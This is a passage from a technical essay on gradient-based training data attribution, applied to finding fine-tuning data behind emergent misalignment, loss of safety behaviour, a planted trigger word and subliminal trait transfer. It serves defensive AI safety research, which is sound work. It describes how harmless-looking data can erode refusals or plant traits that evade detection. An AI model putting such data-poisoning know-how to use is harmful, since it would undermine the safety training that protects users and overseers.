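The inverse matrix corrects for how strongly the other training data constrains movement in each direction. In our example, $C$ has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, so $C^{-1}g$ is (0.2, 1). The training example barely moves the first parameter, where its effect favours the behaviour, but moves the second freely, where its effect opposes the behaviour. The score is therefore 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3. If we swap the two curvatures, the score becomes 2 − 0.15 = +1.85.

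The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. A language model after 375 steps of fine-tuning meets neither condition. The Hessian may also have directions with zero or negative curvature, where inverting it gives infinite or misleading answers. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, then add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*. As $\lambda$ grows, differences in curvature matter less, and for a very large $\lambda$ the influence function ranks examples as the dot product does. Reports of the score therefore need to include $\lambda$.

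The curvature matrix is also enormous, with nearly 700 trillion entries for a single weight matrix of 5,120 by 5,120. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters by using *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of a column (the gradient at the layer's output) and a row (the layer's input). If we assume the column and the row vary independently, the curvature matrix splits into two matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, which we can invert separately. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the directions defined by these smaller matrices, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence.

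TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) makes the inverse manageable by compressing each gradient to a few thousand numbers. It then estimates curvature from inner products among the compressed training gradients and averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of random seeds.

Influence functions also tend to give larger scores to examples with long gradients. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) corrects for this by dividing the influence on the target by $\lVert C^{-1}g \rVert$, the distance the example moves the model. A strange or mislabelled example that changes the model's answers to everything then scores lower than one whose effect is mostly on the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide by the length of the gradient instead, which avoids the curvature calculation that RelatIF needs for each training example.

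It is unclear whether the extra computation in influence functions improves results on language models. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) describes a study by Li and colleagues in which several influence-function approximations performed poorly at detecting harmful fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Better curvature estimates might reduce the approximation errors, but the weak link would affect every score in this section.

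### Making gradients small enough to store

Testing one dataset against one behaviour takes little storage. We can add the training gradients into a single vector as we go, or take each example's inner product with the mean target gradient and then discard the example's gradient. We need compression when we want to keep every example's gradient, so that we can score new behaviours later without recomputing the gradients. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one gradient takes 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the 939,343 gradients that Reddy and colleagues computed would take over a million gigabytes.

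The simplest compression is *random projection*, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to give a vector with only $d$ entries. This preserves inner products on average, but adds an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ to each cosine. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) notes that at $d = 128$ the error would be about 0.09, comparable to the signal in that study, and instead uses a *CountSketch* with 65,536 entries. A CountSketch has one bucket per entry. It assigns each parameter to a bucket and gives it a random plus or minus sign, then adds up the signed gradient entries in each bucket.

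By the same rule, the error with 65,536 entries is about 0.004, which is as large as the gap Nadaf found between the cosines for insecure code and benign chat. Part of the error cancels when two datasets have similar gradients, because the projection distorts both in the same way. Uncompressed gradients are still safer for comparing whole datasets, which requires only a few vectors.

*SimpleLoRIF*, the method of Reddy and colleagues, takes advantage of the column-times-row structure described above. It projects the layer's inputs and output gradients down to 32 numbers each before multiplying them, so the full gradient never exists in memory. Summing over tokens gives a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers per weight matrix. SimpleLoRIF then keeps only the best approximation to this matrix of the form $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have 32 entries each, which leaves 64 numbers. The inner product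 between two examples becomes

$$\sum_{\ell} \left(u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell\right)\left(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell\right)$$

with the sum running over the weight matrices $\ell$. If a transformer layer has seven weight matrices, as is common, four layers come to 1,792 numbers per example. All 939,343 examples then fit in about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The *rank-one* approximation $uv^\top$ comes from an earlier method, *LoRIF* (2026), which reports that it reduces the data read from storage about fortyfold in its own setting but introduces some error. That error could matter for a behaviour test, because a rank-one matrix keeps only the strongest pattern in a gradient. If the strongest pattern in an insecure-code example reflects Python syntax and a weaker one reflects the vulnerability, the approximation could drop the pattern we care about.

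LoRIF also includes a curvature correction, which SimpleLoRIF omits. Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need calibrated influence estimates because they only need to rank examples. This justifies ignoring the overall scale of the scores, but inverse curvature also changes their order, as the two-parameter example shows. A better reason to omit the correction is that the simpler score takes little compute and can be tested by retraining.

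To reduce computation further, they compute gradients only for the last four transformer layers. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, but the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much compute, can stop after four layers. They chose four layers using a test on maths problems. For each test problem, they measured the cosine between its gradient and the nearest training gradient, and checked whether a high value predicted that the model would newly solve the problem after training. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen newly solved problem scores higher than a randomly chosen problem that was not newly solved, so 0.5 is chance.

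Four layers gave an AUC of 0.684 and cut the computing time by about 92%. Two layers gave 0.65, and six or eight did little better than four. Changing the size of the projection hardly mattered. Reading only part of each example saved time but seemed unlikely to work for longer documents.

An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and it measures how well the gradients predict progress in mathematics, so it is not direct evidence that the last four layers are the right ones to use for harmful advice.

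### What the choice of layers can miss

The inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products for each layer, so a score that omits some layers can have the wrong sign. If the last four layers contribute +3 and the earlier ones −4, the full score is −1, but a method that uses only the last four gives +3. When fine-tuning trains an adapter, the relevant parameters are the adapter's, because training does not change frozen parameters even if their gradients are large.

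*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) recommends computing influence scores from the word-embedding layer, which holds one row of parameters per token, instead of the last layer. The paper found that different training examples have large gradients in the last layer that mostly cancel, so an example can get a high score from parameters that training barely moves. This *cancellation effect* was weaker in the word-embedding layer.

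Vitel and Chhabra tested this recommendation on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added noise to the labels of eight language-understanding datasets, scored the training examples using different layers, removed the worst-scoring 30% and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a group of layers had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best in the larger models, and the final classification head usually worked worst. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%. But on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, no choice of layer or score beat removing examples at random.

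In one version of the word-embedding score, only tokens that occur in both the training example and the target example contribute. Insecure Python and harmful medical advice share few tokens beyond punctuation and ordinary words, so this score could miss most of the connection between them.

These results also don't settle whether SimpleLoRIF's last four layers are a bad choice, because a classification head is a separate layer on top of the transformer, and detecting wrong labels is a different task from tracing a broad change in behaviour. But Vitel and Chhabra also found that early, middle and late layers ranked the same training examples quite differently, so a result from one group of layers may not hold for the others.

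How one combines layers can matter as much as which layers one picks. In the image networks Hammoudeh and Lowd examined, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. Their layerwise version of GAS therefore scales each layer's gradient to length one separately. Vitel and Chhabra instead let each layer and each test example vote for the worst training examples. With the same gradients, voting moved TracIn on the classification head from twelfth place to joint first among the configurations for the 7-billion-parameter model.

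A coding mistake can exclude the behaviour altogether. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT", then tried to trace the behaviour to the training examples responsible. An early version of the code saved only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. Those entries covered the embeddings of only the first 43 or so tokens in the vocabulary, which did not include the trigger's tokens. The code ran normally, but every score it produced was meaningless. The CountSketch fixed this by including every parameter. One can check for this kind of mistake by altering only the tokens that express the behaviour and confirming that the saved vector changes.

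### Do the methods agree?

In Isonuma and Titov's next-number experiment, where retraining gives the correct ranking, the scores differed even in which dataset they ranked first. The table shows how retraining and each score ranked the four training datasets, with 1 as the most influential.

| Method | Right task, digits | Right task, words | Other task, digits | Other task, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
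| Retraining | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cosine | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Dot product, one checkpoint | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| TracIn | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Arnoldi and LiSSA both approximate the same inverse curvature matrix, but they ranked the datasets very differently. Cosine exactly matched the order found by retraining, and did so again on the second group of tasks that Isonuma and Titov tried. This is encouraging for cosine, but the evidence is only two correct orderings of four datasets with 256 examples each.

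Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve attribution methods. They fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 combinations. Four methods used gradients: raw, scaled to length one, Adam-adjusted and curvature-adjusted. The other eight used the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or overlap in wording.

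Gradient methods and text-similarity methods gave largely unrelated rankings, so a text search takes less compute but is a poor substitute for a gradient score. The gradient methods tended to place the same documents near each other, but the curvature-adjusted score's rankings had a negligible correlation with those of the simpler gradient scores. An earlier comparison on smaller BERT models had found much higher correlations.

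Schoenegger and Roth also fitted, for each test example, a simple model that uses one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. This gave a more reassuring result, as one gradient method's scores usually predicted another's rankings with more than 75% accuracy. On general instruction-tuning data, however, the Adam-adjusted and curvature-adjusted scores predicted each other with only 56% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

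High accuracy on this measure doesn't imply that two methods agree about direction. The fitted model can reverse the scores, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly. If accuracy is 75% for a given test example, the two rankings must be either fairly similar or fairly close to reversed. A negligible average correlation then suggests that they are similar for some test examples and reversed for others. That may be acceptable when searching for related documents, but it is a serious problem for a test whose result is the sign of the score.

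Agreement between scores can also be misleading. In Nautiyal's experiment, cosine, the dot product, TracIn and a TRAK-style score identified the responsible examples with precision within 0.01 of each other in each of three training runs, and more than four times chance. Ranking by gradient length alone, without using the target behaviour, did about as well. The four scores agreed because they were all detecting which training steps had large gradients.

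Because the scores disagree this much, someone who computes several and reports only one has considerable freedom to choose the result. Schoenegger and Roth raise this risk themselves. It is better to fix the score, the layers and the compression before looking at the target behaviour. When the model will be trained on new data with Adam, the Adam-adjusted inner product over all trainable parameters best approximates the effect of the next step, of these scores.

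## How is a behaviour turned into a gradient?

A behaviour such as giving harmful advice is a tendency in the text that a model *samples*. To measure it, we ask the model questions, let it write answers, and have a judge (usually another model) score them. A gradient, on the other hand, needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. In principle, the rate of harmful answers to a prompt $x$ is such a quantity:

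$$\rho(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every possible answer, so it is infeasible to compute. Practical target losses use only a few answers, and the choice of answers determines what the target gradient measures.

### The loss on example answers

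The simplest target loss is the cross-entropy on $M$ examples of the behaviour:

$$L_b = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)$$

TracIn and LESS both score training data by how it changes the loss on target examples, to first order. This loss doesn't separate the target behaviour from the examples' other features. If the examples are harmful answers to medical questions, the gradient includes everything that would make those answers more probable, such as writing in English, answering in paragraphs and discussing medicine. Ordinary helpful chat shares most of these features, so it can get a positive score without encouraging harm. Comparing the candidate data with a control dataset removes some of this shared contribution, but only to the extent that the two datasets match on such features.

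The source of the examples also matters. Reddy and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to coding, had Claude review the answers, and kept only the clearly misaligned ones. This ensures that the target consists of answers a misaligned model actually writes. However, it requires a misaligned model, which we don't have when screening new data. We could use answers from a different model, but Reddy and colleagues found that the gradient match doesn't always hold for another model's answers.

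### Subtracting safe answers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless-looking instruction data that makes a safety-trained Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. They took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. The safe answers were refusals or explanations of why the model wouldn't help. They then scored each training gradient $g$ by

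$$g \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g \cdot g_{\text{safe}} = g \cdot (g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}})$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the mean gradients of the harmful and safe answers, after scaling each example's gradient to length one. Apart from the scaling, the target gradient is the gradient of the loss on the harmful answers minus the loss on the safe ones.

Subtracting the safe gradient from the harmful one cancels what the two sets of answers have in common, including much of the effect of the topic and of writing fluent English. In the retraining experiments, the lowest-ranked examples damaged the model's safety at least as much as the highest-ranked ones when the ranking used the harmful gradient alone. With the safe gradient subtracted, the highest-ranked examples did more damage.

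But refusals also tend to be short and to open with an apology, while a harmful answer may be a detailed list of steps. The target therefore partly reflects compliance and formatting, and the gradient of a numbered soup recipe could align with it. He et al. found that the most damaging benign examples were mainly bulleted lists and mathematics, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

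If the target behaviour is bad advice rather than compliance, a better contrast is between a harmful and a helpful answer to the same innocent question. Nadaf's margin is close to this and uses answers of similar length. Ordinary chat still overlapped with this margin more than insecure code did, so matching the answers doesn't remove everything that harmless data can share with the target.

He and colleagues computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, analyses only the first token, which also simplifies the mathematics. Looking only at the opening makes sense for refusals but much less sense for subtly wrong advice, where "The recommended dose for an adult is" could begin either a correct answer or a dangerous one. Reddy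 and colleagues use the full text instead, but this includes many tokens unrelated to harm.

### Weighting answers by a judge's score

Paulo and colleagues build the target from answers that the model samples itself. They use 44 questions and sample ten answers to each from the misaligned model. A judge scores every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). Writing $s_k$ for the score of answer $k$ and $\bar{s}$ for the mean score on that question, a target loss of this type is

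$$L_b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (s_k - \bar{s}) \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

with $K = 10$. The weights stay fixed when we differentiate. Suppose four answers to a question score 8, 8, 7 and 1. Their mean is 6, so the weights are +2, +2, +1 and −5. The loss falls when the fourth answer becomes more probable or the others become less so. Because the weights add up to zero, anything that contributes equally to all four gradients cancels, such as the habit of giving advice or writing in English.

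The formula comes from *policy-gradient* training, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that make well-scored answers more probable. These methods rely on the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The slope of the average score is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

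and we can estimate the right-hand side by sampling. Subtracting the mean score reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected gradient. (With ten samples it shrinks the estimate by a tenth, because each answer is included in its own mean.) So if we sum the log-probabilities over tokens and sample from the same model whose gradient we take, this target measures a change in what the model writes, rather than a change in the probability of answers someone chose in advance.

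The target still includes anything that correlates with the judge's score. If misaligned answers are also shorter, the target rewards short answers. The judge's mistakes also affect the target, although Paulo and colleagues found that their judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The average score is not quite the same as the misalignment rate, because Paulo and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 3, whereas the target treats a fall from 9 to 7 much like a fall from 4 to 2.

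The method also needs the model to show the behaviour in some of its answers. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned, so on many questions all ten answers would get similar scores. The weights would then reflect small quirks in the judge's scoring more than any difference in harm. A loss on example answers would still have a usable gradient, which is a good reason to use one when testing data before training.

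### Changing a single word

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in one word. Nautiyal takes the gradient of a sentence with the word that shows the behaviour and subtracts the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word. For harmful advice, a pair might be "It is safe to double the dose" and "It is dangerous to double the dose".

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so the tokens before the changed word have identical gradients in both sentences. If we weight these tokens equally, their gradients cancel exactly when we subtract one sentence's gradient from the other's. Later tokens don't cancel completely because they follow different text. Subtracting the gradients of two sentences that differ by one word still controls for topic, length and style more tightly than subtracting those of two whole answers.

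The difference still includes everything else that distinguishes the two words. Training data that makes the word "safe" more likely, such as a sentence about where to keep a passport, could therefore overlap with the target above. Minimal pairs also suit only behaviours that depend on a word or two. Changing one word probably can't turn an honest answer into a manipulative one, so a target for manipulation needs longer contrasts.

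### The same word in a different place

Nautiyal compared the gradient of the token "QZXBT", the model's learned reply to "frobnitz", with two targets. One was taken where the word occurred in the model's own answers, and the other came from an artificial continuation that put the word at the start of a reply. The table shows the cosine similarities for three training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

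| Run | Word where it really occurred | Word in an artificial continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 (0.211 to 0.248) | −0.027 (−0.040 to −0.012) |
| 1 | 0.114 (0.104 to 0.124) | 0.002 (−0.006 to 0.011) |
| 2 | 0.295 (0.257 to 0.334) | −0.111 (−0.139 to −0.083) |

The artificial target contained the right word, yet its cosine was close to zero in two runs and clearly negative in the third. This can happen because a token's gradient depends on each layer's input, and therefore on the preceding text. The same word can have very different gradients at the start of a reply and in the middle of a sentence.

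The comparison favours the real-context target because both gradients come from the same word in the same kind of text. It also covers only one made-up token, and a behaviour spread across a whole answer might be less sensitive to position. Still, the negative result in run 2 shows that an artificial target can give the wrong sign. For harmful advice, I'd be wary of a target made by forcing every answer to begin with "Sure, here is how", unless the model actually begins its answers that way.

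### When the loss falls but the behaviour doesn't change

Even a target built from realistic answers covers only a few of the things a model could write. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out what one training step does to all the alternatives. A model gives each possible next token a score, its *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a one-token answer, a step on the training example $(x_u, y_u)$ changes the log-probabilities at another prompt $x_o$ by

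$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G$$

The three factors are:

- $G$, the gap between the model's current probabilities at $x_u$ and the training answer. It points from the correct answer toward what the model predicts now, and the minus sign reverses it.
- $K$, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits at $x_o$ and those at $x_u$. It determines how far a change at one prompt carries over to the other.
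- $A$, which converts changes in logits to changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities.

The result is a list with one entry per possible answer. The gradient inner product for a chosen harmful answer, multiplied by the learning rate, is one entry in that list.

Suppose a model answers a question safely 90% of the time, with one harmful wording 9% of the time, and with another harmful wording 1% of the time. A training step raises the logit of the rarer harmful wording by 1, lowers that of the more common one by 1, and leaves the safe answer's logit unchanged. The rarer wording's probability rises to 2.8%, so a target loss computed on it falls from 4.61 to 3.56. But the more common wording's probability drops to 3.4%, so the total rate of harmful answers falls from 10% to 6.3%. The safe answer is still the most likely, so a user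 who always receives the model's top answer would see no change.

This problem is usually less severe in real updates. Ren and Sutherland find that fine-tuning on an answer also slightly raises the probability of similar answers, so the probabilities of different wordings of the same harmful advice should tend to rise together. A target with many wordings is still safer than a target with only one.

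Training a model against one answer can also make other answers less likely. Suppose four possible answers have probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and we train against the last one. The gradient lowers that answer's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer gets the largest boost. If we apply a step of size 1 directly to the logits, the probabilities become 95.4%, 4.2%, 0.39% and 0.016%. The second and third answers have lost probability even though we trained only against the fourth. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*, and show that it is strongest when the answer being trained against was already unlikely.

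Ren and Sutherland use this analysis to explain why the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer often both fall during DPO training. The lost probability went to whatever the model already favoured, so none of the alternative answers they tracked became more probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method on which Paulo and colleagues model their target loss.

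The same problem affects a target that subtracts the loss on safe answers. Its loss can fall even when both the harmful and the safe example become less probable, as long as the safe one's probability falls further. If the model's most probable answer is a differently worded refusal, the model may end up refusing more often while the target gradient indicates a push toward harm. The two losses are therefore worth recording separately, as well as their difference.

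A more direct check is to sample a set of answers before the step, judge whether each is harmful, and then compute each answer's probability after the step. Weighting each answer by its new probability divided by its old one gives an estimate of the new rate of harmful answers. For a small step, this detects much smaller changes than drawing a fresh sample would, but the original sample must contain some harmful answers.

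### Tokens the model already predicts

Cross-entropy gives small gradients to tokens the model predicts confidently, so the tokens that carry a behaviour may contribute little to an example's gradient. If the model predicts the token that carries the behaviour with probability 0.99 and a connecting word with probability 0.3, those probabilities fall short of 1 by 0.01 and 0.7, so the connecting word may dominate the gradient. Scaling the whole gradient to length one doesn't fix this, because it multiplies every token's contribution by the same factor.

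Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, replace cross-entropy with the *negative log-odds*:

$$L_{\text{lo}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Differentiating cross-entropy with respect to the logits gives $p - 1$ for the correct token and $p_i$ for each other token $i$. For the log-odds loss, the slopes are $-1$ and $p_i/(1-p)$. Each cross-entropy slope is $(1-p)$ times the corresponding log-odds slope, so

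$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{lo}}$$

For a single token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. As the token's probability $p$ approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero, while the log-odds gradient at the logits always has a length between 1 and about 1.41.

To test this, Yu and colleagues built CATT, a benchmark in which a language model with 4 billion parameters learns invented facts. One task uses a made-up function that always returns the same made-up value, and the other uses a rule that sends objects to one of two queues. The model can't have seen these facts before, so we know which documents taught them. Attribution methods have to find the $N$ documents that support each fact, and *recall* is the fraction of those documents that appear among a method's top $N$ results.

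Repeating facts across documents made this harder. On the function task with 50 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 reduced TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the EK-FAC influence function's recall from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. The benchmark also has *distractors*, documents with the same wording as the test question but about a different function, which reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. An ordinary keyword search did well in all these settings.

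Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to dilution, since only a few tokens in each document contain the evidence and averaging over the whole document weakens their effect on the score. They tried two remedies: using log-odds gradients for the training documents, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table shows the recall of the plain dot product for a model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

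| Loss for the training gradient | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The log-odds loss also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. When using TRAK, the largest removal reduced factual accuracy by 40% with log-odds and 8% with cross-entropy. Selecting the top ten tokens mattered much less on this benchmark.

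The retraining result is the stronger evidence, because the documents that state a fact aren't always the ones that influence an answer. Each distractor in CATT ends in the same made-up value as the fact it is paired with. Training on "The output of *g*(12) is *v*" could well make the model more likely to complete "The output of *f*(12) is" with *v*. A method that ranks the distractor highly loses recall, even though the distractor may have influenced the answer.

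Neither remedy can be applied directly to a test of whole datasets. Picking the ten highest token scores gives almost any document a positive score, and a longer document has more chances to produce high token scores. That is acceptable for a search, but it makes the sign of the score uninformative.

Using log-odds for the training gradient can also reverse the sign of the inner product. Suppose a training example has two tokens whose log-odds gradients have inner products of +3 and −1 with the target gradient, for a total of +2. If the model predicts the first token with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.2, the cross-entropy contributions are +0.03 and −0.8, for a total of −0.77. Fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, so the next plain gradient step works against the behaviour, even though the example may have encouraged it before the model learnt the first token.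 To forecast the effect of new data, the training gradient should come from the loss that training will use. Log-odds can still be used for the target loss, which only measures the behaviour.

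## At which point in training should the gradients be taken?

Both gradients in the inner product depend on the model's parameters, which change during fine-tuning, so the same data and target loss can give different scores before and after it. When we want to forecast what a dataset will do, we have only the starting model. When we want to explain a behaviour that a model already shows, we could also use the fine-tuned model, which can supply examples of the behaviour for building a target.

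A gradient describes only the next step, so gradients taken after training can mislead about the steps that produced the behaviour. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0. The training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1.5)^2$ and the target loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$. At the start the training gradient is −1.5 and the target gradient is −2, so the inner product is +3, which means that a small training step will lower the target loss. Training then moves $\theta$ to 1.4, and the target loss falls from 1 to 0.16. There the gradients are −0.1 and +0.8, and their inner product is −0.08. The negative sign is correct for the next step, which would raise the target loss slightly, but someone who applied it to the whole run would wrongly conclude that training on the data had suppressed the behaviour.

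| Gradients taken at | What a positive score supports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | A forecast that a first small step on the data will favour the behaviour | The gradients may change after a few steps |
| Checkpoints saved during the run | An account of which way the data pushed at those points | The push may have differed between checkpoints |
| The fine-tuned model | A claim that one more small step would favour the behaviour | Training on the data has already changed both gradients |

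The choice often depends on access. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes people who can rerun the training, people who have its checkpoints, and people who have only the finished model. People outside the organisation that trained the model are usually in the last group. But an influence function computed on the finished model can't distinguish an example's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out.

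### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

Reddy and colleagues scored the same code examples at both ends of training. They used two models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code: the version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters that Betley and colleagues released, and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters that another researcher fine-tuned in the same way. The procedure for each model was:

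1. Take the model's own misaligned answers, collected and checked as described earlier, as the target.
2. Compute SimpleLoRIF gradients for those answers, and for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.
3. Score each code example by its mean similarity to the harmful answers.
4. Compute the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

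They then repeated the scoring with the original models, before any fine-tuning on insecure code, and with the two models' harmful answers swapped.

| Model used for the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC, original model | AUC, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

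In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on the insecure examples, insecure code outscored secure code in 86.5% of pairs, although the harmful answers had nothing to do with code. But in the original Mistral model, secure code outscored insecure code in 57% of pairs, so screening the two datasets before training would have made the harmless one look slightly more suspicious.

The original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better, with an AUC of 0.552, which is on the correct side of 0.5. Reddy and colleagues also tried smaller original models from the same family, and the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter one. With 6,000 examples in each set, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.005 if we treat the examples as independent, so 0.552 and 0.431 are both unlikely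 to be due to which code examples happened to be in the sets. They could still depend on which harmful answers were in the target.

The most awkward result in the table is the AUC of 0.247, which is well below chance. Secure code scores higher than insecure code in 75% of pairs, so reversing the ranking would separate the datasets better than the original ranking did with Qwen's own harmful answers. The gradients clearly contain information about which dataset an example came from. But whether insecure code scores higher depends on who wrote the harmful answers, which is hard to explain if the score is detecting harm.

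### Why might the scores have changed?

Reddy and colleagues conclude that insecure code and broad harm become related in gradient space only after the model has become misaligned. This is possible, because early steps could change how the model represents both kinds of text, so that later steps on insecure code increasingly favour harmful answers. But it would not explain why the early steps moved the model toward misalignment. Nadaf found a small difference between insecure and educational code at the first step, though in a different model and with a target that contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. So the original Mistral model may contain a link that the SimpleLoRIF score is too crude to detect.

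Activations also provide some evidence that the starting model contains usable information about its behaviour after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations on the evaluation prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, were somewhat predictive of its alignment scores afterwards. This doesn't show that the gradient score can extract that information.

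Another complication is that the target changes its meaning between the two measurements. For one question, write $\rho$ for the rate of harmful answers, as before. Dividing its gradient by $\rho$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla \rho}{\rho} = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)}{\rho}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each fraction on the right is the probability that the model gives that particular answer, given that its answer is harmful. So we can estimate the direction that most increases the model's rate of harmful answers by sampling answers from it, keeping the harmful ones and averaging the gradients of their log-probabilities. Averaging over tokens and compressing the gradients both make this approximate. This is a good argument for computing the target at the fine-tuned model, which wrote the answers. At the original model, the gradient of the same answers also includes whatever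 would make that model imitate another model's text.

The training gradients have a more serious problem. Only the insecure examples contain vulnerabilities, but they are also the only ones the fine-tuned model was trained on. Training reduces the model's errors on the examples it sees, which usually shortens their gradients. SimpleLoRIF's formula is an inner product, so if Reddy and colleagues did not rescale the gradients first, differences in length alone could produce an AUC on either side of 0.5. Suppose all code has a cosine of −0.1 with the target, and the gradients have length 1 for insecure examples and 3 for secure ones. The scores are then −0.1 and −0.3, so insecure code scores higher. If the cosine is +0.1, secure code scores higher. Changing the target answers could reverse the cosine's sign and so move the AUC to the other side of 0.5, even if the new answers were just as harmful.

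Even if length plays no part, a high AUC might arise mostly because the secure examples score low. They could score low because training a misaligned model on secure code partly undoes its fine-tuning. That would be a real effect on misalignment, but it would be evidence that secure code repairs a misaligned model, not that insecure code pushes a normal model toward harm. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish these two effects.

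To test whether insecure code scores higher because of exposure during training, one could score *new* insecure code that neither model has trained on. If it outscores new secure code by as much as the original examples did, exposure isn't the explanation. One could also fine-tune the original model on the secure set and check whether secure code then scores higher. Neither test rules out a shared feature other than harm, such as the format of the answers, and the swapped targets give some reason to suspect one.

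Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link from insecure code to unrelated harm is indirect, and so more specific to a particular model and moment in training than the safety damage done by ordinary instruction data. If so, the point in training at which we compute the gradients matters most in the most interesting cases.

### Why does imitating a teacher copy its traits?

In one situation, the inner product at the starting model can be proved to be positive. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) studied "student" models trained on the output of a "teacher" that has some trait. In their main experiment, they prompted the teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to a strict format and fine-tuned the student on them. The student then chose owls much more often when asked about its preferences. Language models prompted to look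 for hidden traits in such data could not find them reliably.

They also proved a theorem about one training step. It is easiest to follow when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

1. Teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher then moves a small distance $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$.
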